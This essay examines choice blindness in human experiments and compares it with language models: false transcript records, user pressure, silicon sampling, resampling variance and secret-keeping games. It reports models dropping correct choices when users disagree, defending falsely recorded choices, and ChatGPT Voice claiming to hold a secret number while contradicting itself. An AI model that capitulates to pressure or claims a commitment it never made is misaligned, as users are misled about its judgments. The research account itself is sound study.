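*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) tested this with photographs of women's faces. Participants looked at two photographs, picked the face they found more attractive, and then looked at it again while they explained their choice. Each participant judged 15 pairs. For three of them, the experimenter used a card trick to swap the photographs, so the participant was looking at the rejected face when asked for reasons.

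*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014) reports that participants noticed only 13% of the swaps immediately. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports that the figure across all conditions of the experiment was no more than 26%. Hall's own study extended the method to the taste of jam and the smell of tea.

One participant, shown a woman they had rejected as if she were their choice, said, "I chose her because she had dark hair." Normally nobody could check such a statement, because dark hair might well have been the reason. Here the experimenter knew it was not, because the participant had chosen someone else.

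These false explanations sounded much like true ones. *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that explanations of real and swapped choices did not differ in emotional engagement, detail or confidence. A follow-up paper, *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006), compared the two sets of explanations by word frequency and meaning, and again found very few differences.

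The comparison shows that a listener would struggle to tell explanations of real choices from explanations of false ones, but not that all of them lack grounds. The researchers suggested that people may confabulate reasons for their real choices too. The explanations should look alike if people build all of them from the same stock of plausible remarks. But they should also look alike if people have good grounds for explaining their real choices and use the same everyday words. Someone could say "She has a nice smile" whether or not the smile affected the choice.

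Tracing each reason to the option it describes is more informative. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, did this with 50 people who compared chatbot replies online, a task like the one companies use to collect human feedback for training. Each person picked the better reply in 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the rejected reply under a heading that said the participant had chosen it, and asked for a written explanation. The table shows what the 200 explanations contained.

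| Content of the justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen reply | 18 | 9.0% |
| Details from the reply the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details from the swapped reply | 42 | 21.0% |
| General praise that could fit either reply | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant had chosen an answer that used the planet Venus to explain why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The answer swapped in for it stated that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Such clear defenses of the swapped reply made up only 23% of the justifications in which people raised no objection. In 38%, people described the reply they had originally chosen. Wu sees this as a sign of implicit memory, but people who wrote from memory without reading the page closely would have produced the same result. Language models did most of the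 sorting, with manual checks, so the percentages are approximate.

### Did people notice and say nothing?

Petter Johansson, who led the 2005 study, told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews afterwards confirmed that the effect was real and that participants had not simply been afraid to speak up, as The Psychologist reports. Later studies make this less certain. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) repeated the face experiment on a computer with 32 people in Singapore, who reported 16.9% of the swaps as they happened. Twelve people reported at least one swap, and another twelve described the swaps when a questionnaire later asked whether they had noticed any problems. When told that some people had received swapped faces, 26 of the 32 said they were among them, although some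 may have been guessing.

In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether people notice a swap without saying so. In their first experiment, 41 people judged 30 pairs of color photographs on a computer, picking the one they thought had the higher rating in a photography contest. For 16 pairs, they then looked at a photograph for five seconds and explained aloud why they had chosen it. Eight of these were photographs they had rejected. At the end, the researchers told participants about the swaps, showed them all the pairs and asked them to pick out the swapped ones.

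Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. They later picked out 115 of the 138 swaps they had not objected to (83%), and picked only about 3% of the pairs without a swap. Only ten people objected to the first swap they saw, but 31 identified it afterwards.

Some of the 41 may have worked this out after the reveal, by looking at both photographs again and realizing which one they preferred. That can't explain every case, because 30 of them had already mentioned the changed selections when the researchers asked whether anything about the experiment was special.

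The second experiment had 23 participants and used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as many earlier studies had. Participants objected to 60% of the swaps. They later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had let pass (29%), and wrongly identified 9% of the other pairs as swapped. The evidence that people notice swaps without saying so is therefore much weaker for faces. Some participants may never have noticed a swap, while others may have noticed one but forgotten which pair it involved, because unfamiliar faces are hard to remember.

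Grassi and colleagues also measured participants' pupils, which widen in response to surprise. Pupils were wider when people saw a swapped photograph than when they saw their real choice, even if they did not object. The most important swaps are those that people neither reported at the time nor identified later. For the color photographs, the researchers had usable recordings of only 16 such swaps, from 11 people. Pupils were slightly wider, but the difference could easily be due to chance. For the faces, pupils were clearly wider. People might have noticed these swaps too, but pupils also widen with mental effort, which is how another research team had interpreted a similar result.

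Of the ten participants who never objected to a swapped color photograph, nine said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing them. One person reacted to the first swaps with remarks such as "Huh? I did not choose that" and then explained the choice anyway. The participants were doing what they thought the task required, so their explanations were not sincere and therefore not confabulations.

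This doesn't settle how many people noticed the swaps in 2005. Grassi's participants had eight chances to notice a swap instead of three, and they objected more often as the experiment continued. People may also suspect a computer error more readily than a card trick. But the 2005 participants had a reason to keep quiet, since objecting to an experimenter in person is more awkward than complaining about a computer. In Wu's study, nine of the 50 participants kept quiet about every swap but described the swapping in a questionnaire at the end.

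### Political answers one week later

Most people have little at stake in a choice between strangers' faces, so they may not mind which one they defend. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues tested political opinions instead in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018). In their first experiment, 140 people at a Swedish university marked their agreement with 12 statements about education, health care and the environment on a line, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100.

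The experimenter then went through four of the answers with each participant on a tablet, which had secretly moved two of the marks to the other side of the midpoint. Participants read each statement aloud and said whether they agreed with it, and half of them, chosen at random, also had to explain why. All of them rated the statements again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 232 people.

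Participants could correct any answer, but they accepted about half of the false ones. They had been less confident about the answers they accepted than about those they corrected. In the second experiment, people who did well on a short test of analytical thinking made more corrections, while people who said they were more involved in politics did not.

In the first experiment, people gave new ratings a few minutes after accepting a false answer, and 73% of these ratings were on the false answer's side of the midpoint. A week later, 41% still were. In the second experiment, the figures were 67% and 47%. Some ratings would have crossed the midpoint anyway. When the tablet had displayed the true answer, 12% of ratings in the first experiment and 17% in the second had crossed it a week later, similar to the 14% in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study of moral dilemmas.

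The next table combines the two experiments and gives the approximate average shift toward the false answer, in points on the 100-point scale, among people who accepted that answer.

| What people did with the false answer | A few minutes later | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Only acknowledged it | 20 | 10 |
| Also argued for it | 30 | 20 |

Arguing for the false answer seems to have made people hold on to it. However, this comparison leaves out everyone who corrected the answer, and people who had to explain themselves made more corrections (53% against 44% in the first experiment, and 56% against 46% in the second). Looking for arguments may have reminded people with firm opinions of what they really thought. If so, those who still accepted the false answer would have had weaker opinions and might have shifted further even without explaining themselves.

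Across all the false answers, including the ones people corrected, Strandberg and colleagues found that having to argue added only about three points to the shift after a few minutes, which could be chance. In the first experiment, people's initial confidence had almost no effect on how far they shifted, which is evidence against the idea that weaker opinions explain the difference. How long people argued for a false answer they had accepted also made no detectable difference. The evidence that arguing strengthens a false answer is therefore suggestive, but weaker than the evidence that accepting one changes later ratings.

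Both follow-ups recorded only ratings. They show that answers changed, but not whether people still gave the same reasons for them a week later.

### A mistaken belief or a new choice?

Suppose a shopper picks a blue coat, but the shop packs a gray one by mistake. At home, she says she chose the gray coat because it is more elegant. She may still prefer the blue coat and be wrong about which one she chose. Philosophers call this interpretation choice error. On a second interpretation, choice change, she now prefers the gray coat because she believes she chose it. Her reason then correctly describes her current preference, but she hasn't noticed that the preference is new.

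Some philosophers argue that choice change fits at least some of the experiments better, especially those on moral and political opinions. They point out that we normally believe people who sincerely tell us what they prefer and can defend it. A different answer a few minutes earlier is not enough reason to disbelieve them, because people often change their minds without knowing why. People's later answers also tend to move toward the option they defended, as they did in the political study. Strandberg and colleagues similarly suggest that people partly infer their opinions from what they believe they have said before.

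If accepting a false record created a new preference, people should keep that preference after learning about the manipulation, or at least have trouble recovering the old one. Sagana and colleagues found little sign of this. They asked 88 people to rate from 1 to 10 how sympathetic 20 women looked, then showed them some of their ratings and asked for reasons. The researchers had raised or lowered three of these ratings by three points, and participants noticed 40.5% of the changes. After a few questionnaires, the researchers told participants that some ratings had been false and asked them to recall the originals.

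When recalling their original ratings, participants gave the false rating in only 2.7% of cases, and 84.5% of their answers were within one point of the original. They remembered the exact rating for 43% of the changes they had missed and 52% of those they had noticed, a difference that could be due to chance. The false ratings had a small effect. Recalled ratings were off by an average of 0.53 points after a change and 0.27 points otherwise, and those given after a change tended to shift toward the false rating.

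The warning gave people a reason to distrust what they had seen, so the 2.7% can't show how many had believed the false rating before the warning. They may also have rated the faces again instead of remembering their first ratings. In either case, few of them had lost their original opinion. The result is harder to reconcile with an experiment by Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom, who swapped pictures of faces and of abstract patterns and found that people often remembered the swapped picture as their own choice. Part of the explanation may be that people can give an in-between answer when they rate a picture, but not when they have to pick one of two.

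Taya and colleagues found that swapping the faces temporarily weakened people's preferences but did not reverse them on average. Participants rated each face after the choices, and again about two weeks later. On the first day, they rated the faces they had actually chosen above the ones they had rejected by 0.38 standard deviations for swapped pairs, compared with 0.68 for choices they had not had to explain. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.55 and 0.54.

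The evidence for choice change is therefore more convincing for political opinions than for faces. Even so, the change in political opinions was temporary for many people, since more than half of the ratings that followed an accepted false answer were no longer on the false side after a week. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people may combine conflicting memories of their original answer and the false record. That would explain why the average rating initially moved only partway toward the false answer.

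Which interpretation is right affects how much such reasons count against someone's rational agency, but "I chose her because she had dark hair" is false under both. The participant didn't choose her, though her dark hair may be why he prefers her now.

### Telling a model that it chose the other reply

Wu ran a similar test on 15 language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model picked the better chatbot reply in each of 200 pairs and explained why. A follow-up message in the same conversation, written in three versions, then asked about the choice.

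In the misattribution condition, Wu calmly told the model that it had preferred the reply it had rejected, and asked what made that reply stronger. In the pressure condition, Wu named the model's real choice but added that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. In the control condition, Wu named the real choice without pressure, using the same words as in the misattribution condition except for the reply's label. This let Wu separate the effect of the false record from the effect of asking twice.

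Nine of the models almost always corrected the false record, accepting it in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. Disagreement from the user had a much larger effect, with the median model switching to the other reply 91.4% of the time. This figure covers 13 models because a coding error had combined the disagreement with the false record for the other two. Many models could therefore state correctly what they had chosen but still abandoned the choice when the user disagreed.

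In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 accepted only one of 100 false records, but in that case its stated reasons reversed. The model had first preferred reply B, praising it for steering the conversation toward practical steps, and had criticized reply A as vague. When a message falsely stated that it had preferred A, the model praised A for directly addressing the request and criticized B for introducing a confusing tangent.

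A model that accepts a false record of its choice may still know what it chose. It may read a request to explain what makes A stronger as an instruction to argue for A, since models are trained to follow instructions. Similarly, Grassi's participants defended photographs they knew they had rejected, because they thought that was the task.

Wu then tested how models recognized the false record by running a second version in which the model's first answer contained only the label of its choice, with no explanation. Four models accepted the false record significantly more often in this version, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still corrected nearly all the false records, and one did better than before. The correct label was in the conversation in both versions, but the four models were more likely to use it when they also had an explanation to refer to. Wu concludes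 that some models were matching the user's message against their earlier text without monitoring their own choices in any deeper sense.

Models also accepted more false records when human raters had favored the reply the model didn't choose. Wu called the model's preference "weak" in these cases, but human ratings don't measure how close the model's own decision was. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates for current models may be different.

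### Hiding or replacing a model's earlier answer

Wu's models could always look up their real answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, altered the conversation. They asked the model Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city. In a second prompt, they gave Gemma advice attributed to another model, along with that model's stated accuracy, and let Gemma answer again. They had invented the adviser, so they could make its answer agree with Gemma's, make it contradict Gemma's, or leave the advice blank. They left Gemma's first answer visible in some conditions and replaced it with "xx" in others.

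Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it could not. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. Without advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer. This is choice-supportive bias, a tendency to favor an option because one has already chosen it. GPT-4o and o1-preview showed it too.

When the model's earlier answer was hidden, some of its changes of answer were ordinary sampling variation, like that between fresh conversations. A visible answer suppresses this variation. Suppose a model picks Tim over Arya in 70% of fresh conversations. Once "Tim" is in the transcript, it may repeat that choice every time the user asks, and look much more certain than it is. Kumaran and colleagues found that seeing its own answer also raised the probability Gemma gave to that answer by about 0.21, although the answer contained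 no new information about the city.

The bias disappeared when the researchers attributed the first answer to a different model of similar size. Gemma then chose a different answer 33.2% of the time when it could see the first one and 31.3% when it couldn't. The bias therefore depended on the conversation presenting the answer as Gemma's own. If Gemma had only used the visible answer as a clue to the right latitude, another model's answer should have had about the same effect.

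One of the experiments comes close to a choice blindness test. Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and the researchers replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma rejected the false answer 74.5% of the time and kept it in the remaining quarter of cases. When its real answer was visible, it changed that answer only 8.8% of the time. These figures average over the different kinds of advice, so misleading advice may explain some of the errors.

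Kumaran and colleagues measured answers and confidence, but not reasons. A model that had to explain an answer falsely recorded as its own in the transcript would probably often defend it, since explanations tend to fit the answer already in the text.

### Memory and transcripts

People failed to object to 91% of the swaps in Wu's study, while most of the models accepted fewer than 2% of the false records. This doesn't mean that the models knew their own choices better, because the participants had to rely on memory. They saw only the rejected reply and a false heading, whereas the models had both replies, their own choice and usually their reasons in the context window. A fair comparison would show the participants both replies and their own written choice.

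A model can look consistent in a continued conversation by reading the transcript. A person who repeats a reason has to remember it or arrive at it again, and an experimenter can make both harder by controlling what the person sees. A model in a fresh conversation can't see its earlier choice, so it has nothing to check a false record against.

A transcript is more complete than human memory but easier to falsify. When an experimenter swaps a photograph, the participant may still remember the original, as many of Grassi's participants did. When somebody edits an answer in a model's transcript, the original is gone. The model can detect the edit only by judging the options again and comparing its new answer with the recorded one, which is probably how Gemma rejected most of the odd numbers. This works for easy questions, but in a close decision between Tim and Arya, the second judgment could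 favor either candidate, so it would often fail to expose the edit.

An experiment closer to the face study would replace a model's recorded choice, delete its original explanation, and ask the model why it made the choice now on record. Researchers could then trace each reason to one of the two options, as Wu did with people. They would also need to separate acceptance from compliance, perhaps by first asking people and models which option they chose, then why, and by warning some of them that the record might contain errors. Sagana's participants hardly ever repeated a false rating after such a warning, so acceptance may depend heavily on whether the speaker has reason to doubt the record.

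## Whether resampling is like re-asking one person or polling many

Suppose a model recommends Tim in ten fresh conversations, citing his experience in six of them and his education in four. This could be like asking one person ten times, in which case her reasons are unstable, or like asking ten people once each, in which case each may have a stable reason.

The law of total variance separates these two kinds of variation. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, apply it to people who take part in a study. For an answer $Y$ from a person $P$, it reads:

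$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{E[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid P)]}_{\text{within people}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(E[Y \mid P])}_{\text{between people}}$$

Within-person variance is how much a person's answers to the same question differ from occasion to occasion, averaged over everyone. Between-person variance is how much people's typical answers differ from each other. The two add up to the total variance in a poll.

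### Two towns with the same poll result

Two hypothetical towns each hold a yes-or-no poll about a new tram line, with "yes" scored as 1 and "no" as 0. In the settled town, 70% of people always say yes and 30% always say no. In the wavering town, each person says yes with probability 0.7 every time they are asked.

| | Settled town | Wavering town |
|---|---|---|
| Poll result | 70% yes | 70% yes |
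| Average within-person variance | 0 | 0.21 |
| Between-person variance | 0.21 | 0 |
| Total variance | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Same answer when re-asked | 100% | 58% |

A pollster who asks each person this question once can't tell the towns apart, however many people they ask. Asking the same people again would distinguish the towns, because nobody in the settled town would change their answer, while 42% of people in the wavering town would.

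Fresh samples from a model are like answers to an anonymous poll. A researcher can run a prompt a thousand times and collect 700 yeses, but nothing marks any two samples as answers from the same respondent. The results could represent a thousand people with fixed answers or one person who answers at random each time, with a 70% chance of saying yes. Likewise, if 600 replies cite experience as the reason and 400 cite education, either explanation fits.

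### Linked questions and planted answers

People carry their opinions from one question to the next, so a pollster can also tell the towns apart by asking each person two linked questions. Suppose 70% say yes to the tram line, and 70% say yes to higher parking charges to pay for it. If the same people in the settled town support both, the pollster can predict each person's answer about parking perfectly from their answer about the tram. If every answer in the wavering town is a separate draw, knowing the first answer doesn't help the pollster predict the second.

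The equivalent test for a model is to ask both questions in one conversation and repeat this in many fresh conversations. But a link between the answers would not prove that each conversation had its own respondent with settled views, because the model can read its first answer in the transcript and give a second answer that fits.

Researchers can check for this with a control. In some conversations, they write the model's first answer themselves, choosing "yes" or "no" at random, and then ask about parking. The table shows how often the second answer would be "yes" in three idealized cases.

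| Who answers | After own "yes" | After own "no" | After planted "yes" | After planted "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with settled opinions | 100% | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Separate random draws | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| A model that follows its transcript | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The figures for settled people assume that they ignore the planted answer. Real people would often go along with it, as participants in the Swedish study of political attitudes did about half the time.

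For a model that replies with a single word, we can work out the result without running the test. A planted "yes" leaves the same text in the conversation as a "yes" that the model sampled, so the model computes the same probabilities for what comes next, apart from small numerical differences. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, looked for other places where a model might keep an unspoken choice. The parameters are fixed and shared by all users, and the intermediate results that the server stores follow entirely from the text and the parameters. The model therefore keeps no record of a "decision" that it doesn't write down as tokens.

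A hundred conversations that start from the same prompt are therefore in the same state before the model writes its first word, like the residents of the wavering town. They diverge only through what the model writes in each one. After that, each conversation may be as consistent as a resident of the settled town.

The control is more informative when the conversation includes the model's reasoning as well as its answer. Many models reason before they reply, and some services keep that reasoning for later turns. A researcher can leave the reasoning unchanged, reverse the recorded answer, and see which one the model follows when it answers the next question.

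### What lasts in people's answers

Real people fall somewhere between the two towns. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) estimates where, using a survey of 2,058 people who answered more than 500 questions in four waves. The last wave repeated some earlier questions, a median of about four weeks after people first answered them. The main analysis covers 49 of the repeated questions, with all answers converted to a 0–100 scale.

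For each question, the researchers subtracted the average answer from each person's answer to get that person's deviation. If the average is 50 and Maya answers 70, her deviation is +20. If she answers 60 four weeks later, her deviation is +10. Over all the people and questions, 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable, meaning that both occasions shared it, and the other 38.8% had changed. In terms of the law of total variance, about three fifths of the variance was between people and two fifths was within them.

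The researchers call the part that changed "noise", but it includes real changes of mind as well as misreadings and careless clicks. Only 1.3 percentage points of it came from people who gave generally higher or lower answers the second time.

Most of the stable part was specific to both the person and the question. Some people give higher answers than others to nearly everything, but this accounted for only 6.4 of the 61.2 points. The remaining 54.8 points came from differences such as Maya supporting a carbon tax more than most people do and a sugar tax less. Knowing what someone is like in general therefore helps fairly little in predicting her answer to a particular question.

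The survey's creators also had GPT-4.1-mini answer in place of each participant. Each prompt included a persona, a description of the participant based on what they had said earlier about their background, personality and economic preferences, but not on their answers to the 49 questions. The model recovered about a third of people's general tendency to answer high or low, but only about a tenth of the much larger part of their answers that was specific to each combination of person and question. The participants' own answers from four weeks earlier recovered 58% of that part. They did not recover all of it because they contained noise too.

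On ten questions about whether participants supported various policies, the model recovered person-specific signal amounting to 13.4% of the variance in deviations. On 29 questions outside the policy task, it recovered only 0.4%, although people's answers to those questions were nearly as stable. The personas may have lacked the relevant facts, or the model may have failed to use them. The personas did contain some useful facts, because ridge regression, a simple statistical method, used the same records to explain 15.35% of the variance in deviations, compared with the model's 5.28%. However, the regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same questions.

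Ordinary accuracy scores don't show this weakness. The model scored 72.65 out of 100 for accuracy, not far below the 81.63 the researchers got by comparing each participant's two sets of answers. But predicting the average answer for everyone scored 75.56. Most people are fairly close to the average on most questions, so a model can score well while hardly distinguishing one person from another.

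In another of the study's datasets, richer personas helped a little. GPT-4.1's predictions explained 0.10% of the variance in deviations with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographic facts and 4.44% with the full record of earlier answers. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better. When the researchers matched each participant with the predictions for another participant, the 4.44% figure fell to at most 0.036%, so the model was using the personas.

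This evidence is all about answers. Nobody in the study gave reasons, and the split between stable and changing reasons could be quite different.

### Simulated respondents

In silicon sampling, researchers use a model to stand in for people in a survey. The model gives varied answers, which can make it look like a crowd. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, tested GPT-5.4 this way. They gave the model 14 demographic facts about each of 2,012 real survey respondents in Singapore and had it answer 27 questions about immigration and ethics 30 times per respondent.

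The simulated answers varied much less than the real ones. On average, their standard deviation was 23% or 24% of the human one, depending on how the researchers delivered the questions. On eight questions, including those about theft and bribery, all 60,360 simulated respondents gave the same answer. Answers to the question about homosexuality varied far more, with a standard deviation 66% to 70% of the human one.

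Ahn and colleagues found a less extreme version of this. In three of their four datasets, the typical standard deviation of the simulated answers was 49%, 58% or 63% that of the human answers. In the fourth, which consisted of GPT-3's answers to four questions in an American political survey, it was 99%.

All of these figures combine variation between personas and between samples of the same prompt. Suppose a model says yes to the tram in 90% of runs when it plays a student and in 50% when it plays a retiree. With equal numbers of each, 70% of the answers are yes, and the total variance is again 0.21. Of this, 0.17 comes from variation between runs of the same persona and 0.04 from the difference between the personas. The researcher introduced that 0.04 by writing two prompts, so it shows that the model responds to descriptions of people, but it doesn't show that resampling a single prompt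 is like polling many people.

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) measured variation between repeated runs separately from variation between profiles, submitting each respondent's profile ten times at a temperature of 0.2. Its measure, Krippendorff's alpha, compares disagreement between runs of the same profile with disagreement among all the answers. An alpha of 1 means repeated runs never disagreed. On two survey questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.97 and 0.98, so nearly all the variation in their answers came from the profiles. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 and 0.77, so its repeated runs disagreed much more. The low temperature probably raised all these scores.

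Personas can become more varied without making the simulation more faithful. After GPT-4.1 was trained on people's real answers, its spread in one of Ahn and colleagues' datasets rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the person-specific signal it recovered fell from 4.31% of the variance to 1.71%, so the personas resembled the people they were meant to represent even less.

Much of a persona's effect may come from a general expectation about a group. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small open models simulate respondents from 30 European countries. When the descriptions gave only gender, age and birth year, the simulated country averages were almost uncorrelated with the real ones (median correlation −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52, and further personal details gave no consistent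 improvement. The models could barely predict individuals with any of the descriptions.

The transcript problem also arises with simulated respondents. Lam and colleagues compared sending the model all the questions at once with sending them in small batches in fresh sessions. Real people's views on casual sex and on sex outside marriage had an association of 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simulated answers, it was 0.57 with small batches and 0.88 with all the questions at once. One would expect this if the model used its earlier answers as a guide to later ones, although nobody tested this by planting answers. Sending all the questions at once still reproduced the overall pattern of associations somewhat better than small batches did.

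Researchers make many such decisions besides how to present the questions. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, reanalyzed a well-known silicon sampling study with 66 alternative setups. Across these setups, the correlation between the patterns in the simulated and human answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

### Averaging repeated guesses

Averaging many people's guesses usually gives a better estimate than a single guess, because some of their errors cancel out. *Measuring the crowd within again* describes a 2008 study in which the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested whether averaging one person's repeated guesses has the same benefit. Participants answered eight general knowledge questions and then, unexpectedly, had to make a second, different guess for each, some immediately and others three weeks later. The average of a person's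 two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, and the benefit was larger after the delay.

Vul and Pashler reported that asking the same person for a second guess immediately helped about a tenth as much as asking another person, and that asking three weeks later helped about a third as much.

The variance split explains why. If $W$ is the variance of errors within a person and $B$ the variance between people, averaging two independent guesses by one person lowers the expected squared error by $W/2$. Averaging guesses by two people lowers it by $(W+B)/2$. The ratio of these benefits is

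$$\frac{W}{W+B}$$

which is the within-person share of the variance. By this formula, about a tenth of the variance in Vul and Pashler's study was within people when they guessed again at once, and about a third after three weeks. The 38.8% that Ahn and colleagues found after four weeks is similar, but their questions were mostly not factual ones, so the match may be a coincidence.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) ran a comparable test on 15 open models, using 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They measured errors in powers of ten and averaged up to 30 sampled answers from the same model.

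Thirty samples reduced the error by a median of 1.7% compared with one sample. If each sample's error had been the same size but randomly too high or too low, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%. Errors correlated at 0.906 between two samples from the same model and at 0.591 between samples from two different models. If the models were equally accurate, a second sample from the same model would therefore provide about a quarter of the benefit of a sample from another model. This fraction is between Vul and Pashler's figures for re-asking a person immediately and after three weeks.

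Teams of five different models with similar accuracy made errors 6.6% smaller than teams made up of only one of those models, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. The models were fairly small, with at most 72 billion parameters, and most of the data came from runs at a temperature of 0.4. Raising the temperature as high as 1.0 changed the teams' errors by about 1% at most.

Discussion doesn't seem to turn copies of one model into a useful crowd either. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, had groups of models deliberate before giving estimates, in tasks that included peer review and sports forecasting. Deliberation helped groups of different models but not groups of identical copies.

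The model results show that repeated samples lack the diversity that makes a human crowd useful, but they don't prove that only one respondent is behind those samples. A crowd of people who all shared the same mistake would gain just as little from averaging. Averaging can also fail to help because the guesses barely vary. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) had people estimate how many stars they had seen on a screen. Averaging each person's own guesses helped untrained participants, but it no longer helped after practice with feedback, because people then gave almost the same answer every time. Averaging across people still helped.

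### The object nobody chose

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) consider a game in which a chatbot has to think of the object. A person would pick something and stick to it, but the chatbot only produces answers that fit its earlier ones, so many objects may still be possible at any point in the game.

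Suppose the user gives up and asks what the object was, and the chatbot names one that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. This could not happen if the chatbot had settled on an object at the start. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a web application that uses a short version of the game to teach students this point.

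Shanahan and colleagues use the object as an analogy for the character a chatbot plays. In their view, a model maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than committing to one in advance, and each new piece of text narrows the range. They compare the model to an improvising actor, who works out the part while playing it.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested this idea systematically in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. A model chose a secret word and answered guesses about its letters. After a few turns, the researchers copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked for the word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word that still fitted all the clues. A player with a fixed secret would say yes to exactly one word. Models that could see only the public conversation failed regardless of size.

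The researchers also proved that such a model can't succeed reliably. If two words still fit the clues but call for different answers to the next guess, the correct answer depends on which word the model has chosen. The public conversation doesn't contain that information, so the probabilities of the model's answers are the same for either word.

Kocakir and Ugurdag saw this failure in a current product on November 26, 2026, when they played five games against ChatGPT Voice. Each time, the assistant claimed to have chosen a five-digit number and then gave feedback on guesses. It contradicted itself in all five games, with the first contradiction coming between the fourth and seventh turns. At the end, it either named a number that conflicted with most of its feedback or said it had forgotten the number. Counting errors could explain some of the contradictions, but they can't easily explain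 a number that conflicts with most of the feedback.

A model can keep a secret if it has somewhere to write it down. Shanahan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a hidden monologue would be enough, and Baldelli and colleagues found that keeping the model's private reasoning between turns restored consistency. Newer Claude models keep this reasoning by default, and OpenAI lets developers keep it. The example therefore describes a model that has not written down its choice, which is still common but no longer true of every system.

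Playing consistently doesn't show that a secret exists, either. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated an ideal host that never picks a number but always gives feedback that fits at least one possible number. Its games took 5.92 guesses on average, the same as games against a host with a real secret. Similarly, consistent answers to linked questions within a conversation could come from a respondent who had a view from the start or from one who formed it along the way. To tell the difference, an experimenter has to rerun the conversation from the same point, which is possible with a model but not with a person.

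A researcher can do the same with reasons. Suppose a model has picked Tim without explaining why, and the researcher asks "Why?" and regenerates the reply ten times. If six replies cite experience and four cite education, the model had not settled on one explanation when it made the choice. Unlike the different secret objects, though, the different reasons can all be true, because a choice can have several causes.

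### What counts as the respondent

How a model's total variance of 0.21 divides into variance within and between respondents depends on what counts as the respondent. If the respondent is the model's weights together with the prompt, all of the variance between fresh runs is within one respondent, because every run starts from the same state. If the respondent is the character that forms in a conversation, much of that variance is between respondents, because each character may stick to its own answer.

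One view is that resampling a model is like re-asking one person, with the weights as the respondent and the variation between replies as noise. Every run does start in the same state, and samples from one model mostly repeat each other's errors, which fits this view. On this view, ten stated reasons are ten measurements of one thing, so no single reply gives "the" reason, and a researcher can report at most how often each reason comes up. The comparison with a person is imperfect because a model that gives a new reason in a fresh conversation can't have reconsidered the old one.

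Resampling a model might be like polling many people, because models learn from text by a vast number of people. If so, when a model cites experience in 60% of runs and education in 40%, the figures would estimate how many people would give each reason, and the variation would not be inconsistency. In *ChatGPT vs Social Surveys*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 generate samples of Americans as if it were drawing them from a population. One sample was 21% Black, compared with 12% in the census. The proportion of women was identical in all ten batches they compared, although random samples of real people would almost never match so exactly. These results and the narrow spread of simulated opinions make it unsafe to read the frequencies of a model's reasons as a poll.

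Using many different models doesn't reliably work like polling many people either. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), 105 models from more than twenty labs had to name a tree in one word, and 95% of the answers were "oak". In 18 of 20 categories, the models' answers were more concentrated than those of people doing similar tasks.

*GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (Ong, 2024) distinguishes the view that outputs mimic individual people from the view that they summarize what people in general think or know. Researchers who mistake such a summary for individuals will draw biased conclusions. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) offers an explanation for why a model might give the most common view. If 70% of users would say yes and the model doesn't know which kind of user it is talking to, always saying yes matches the user 70% of the time, while saying yes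 in 70% of replies matches 58% of the time.

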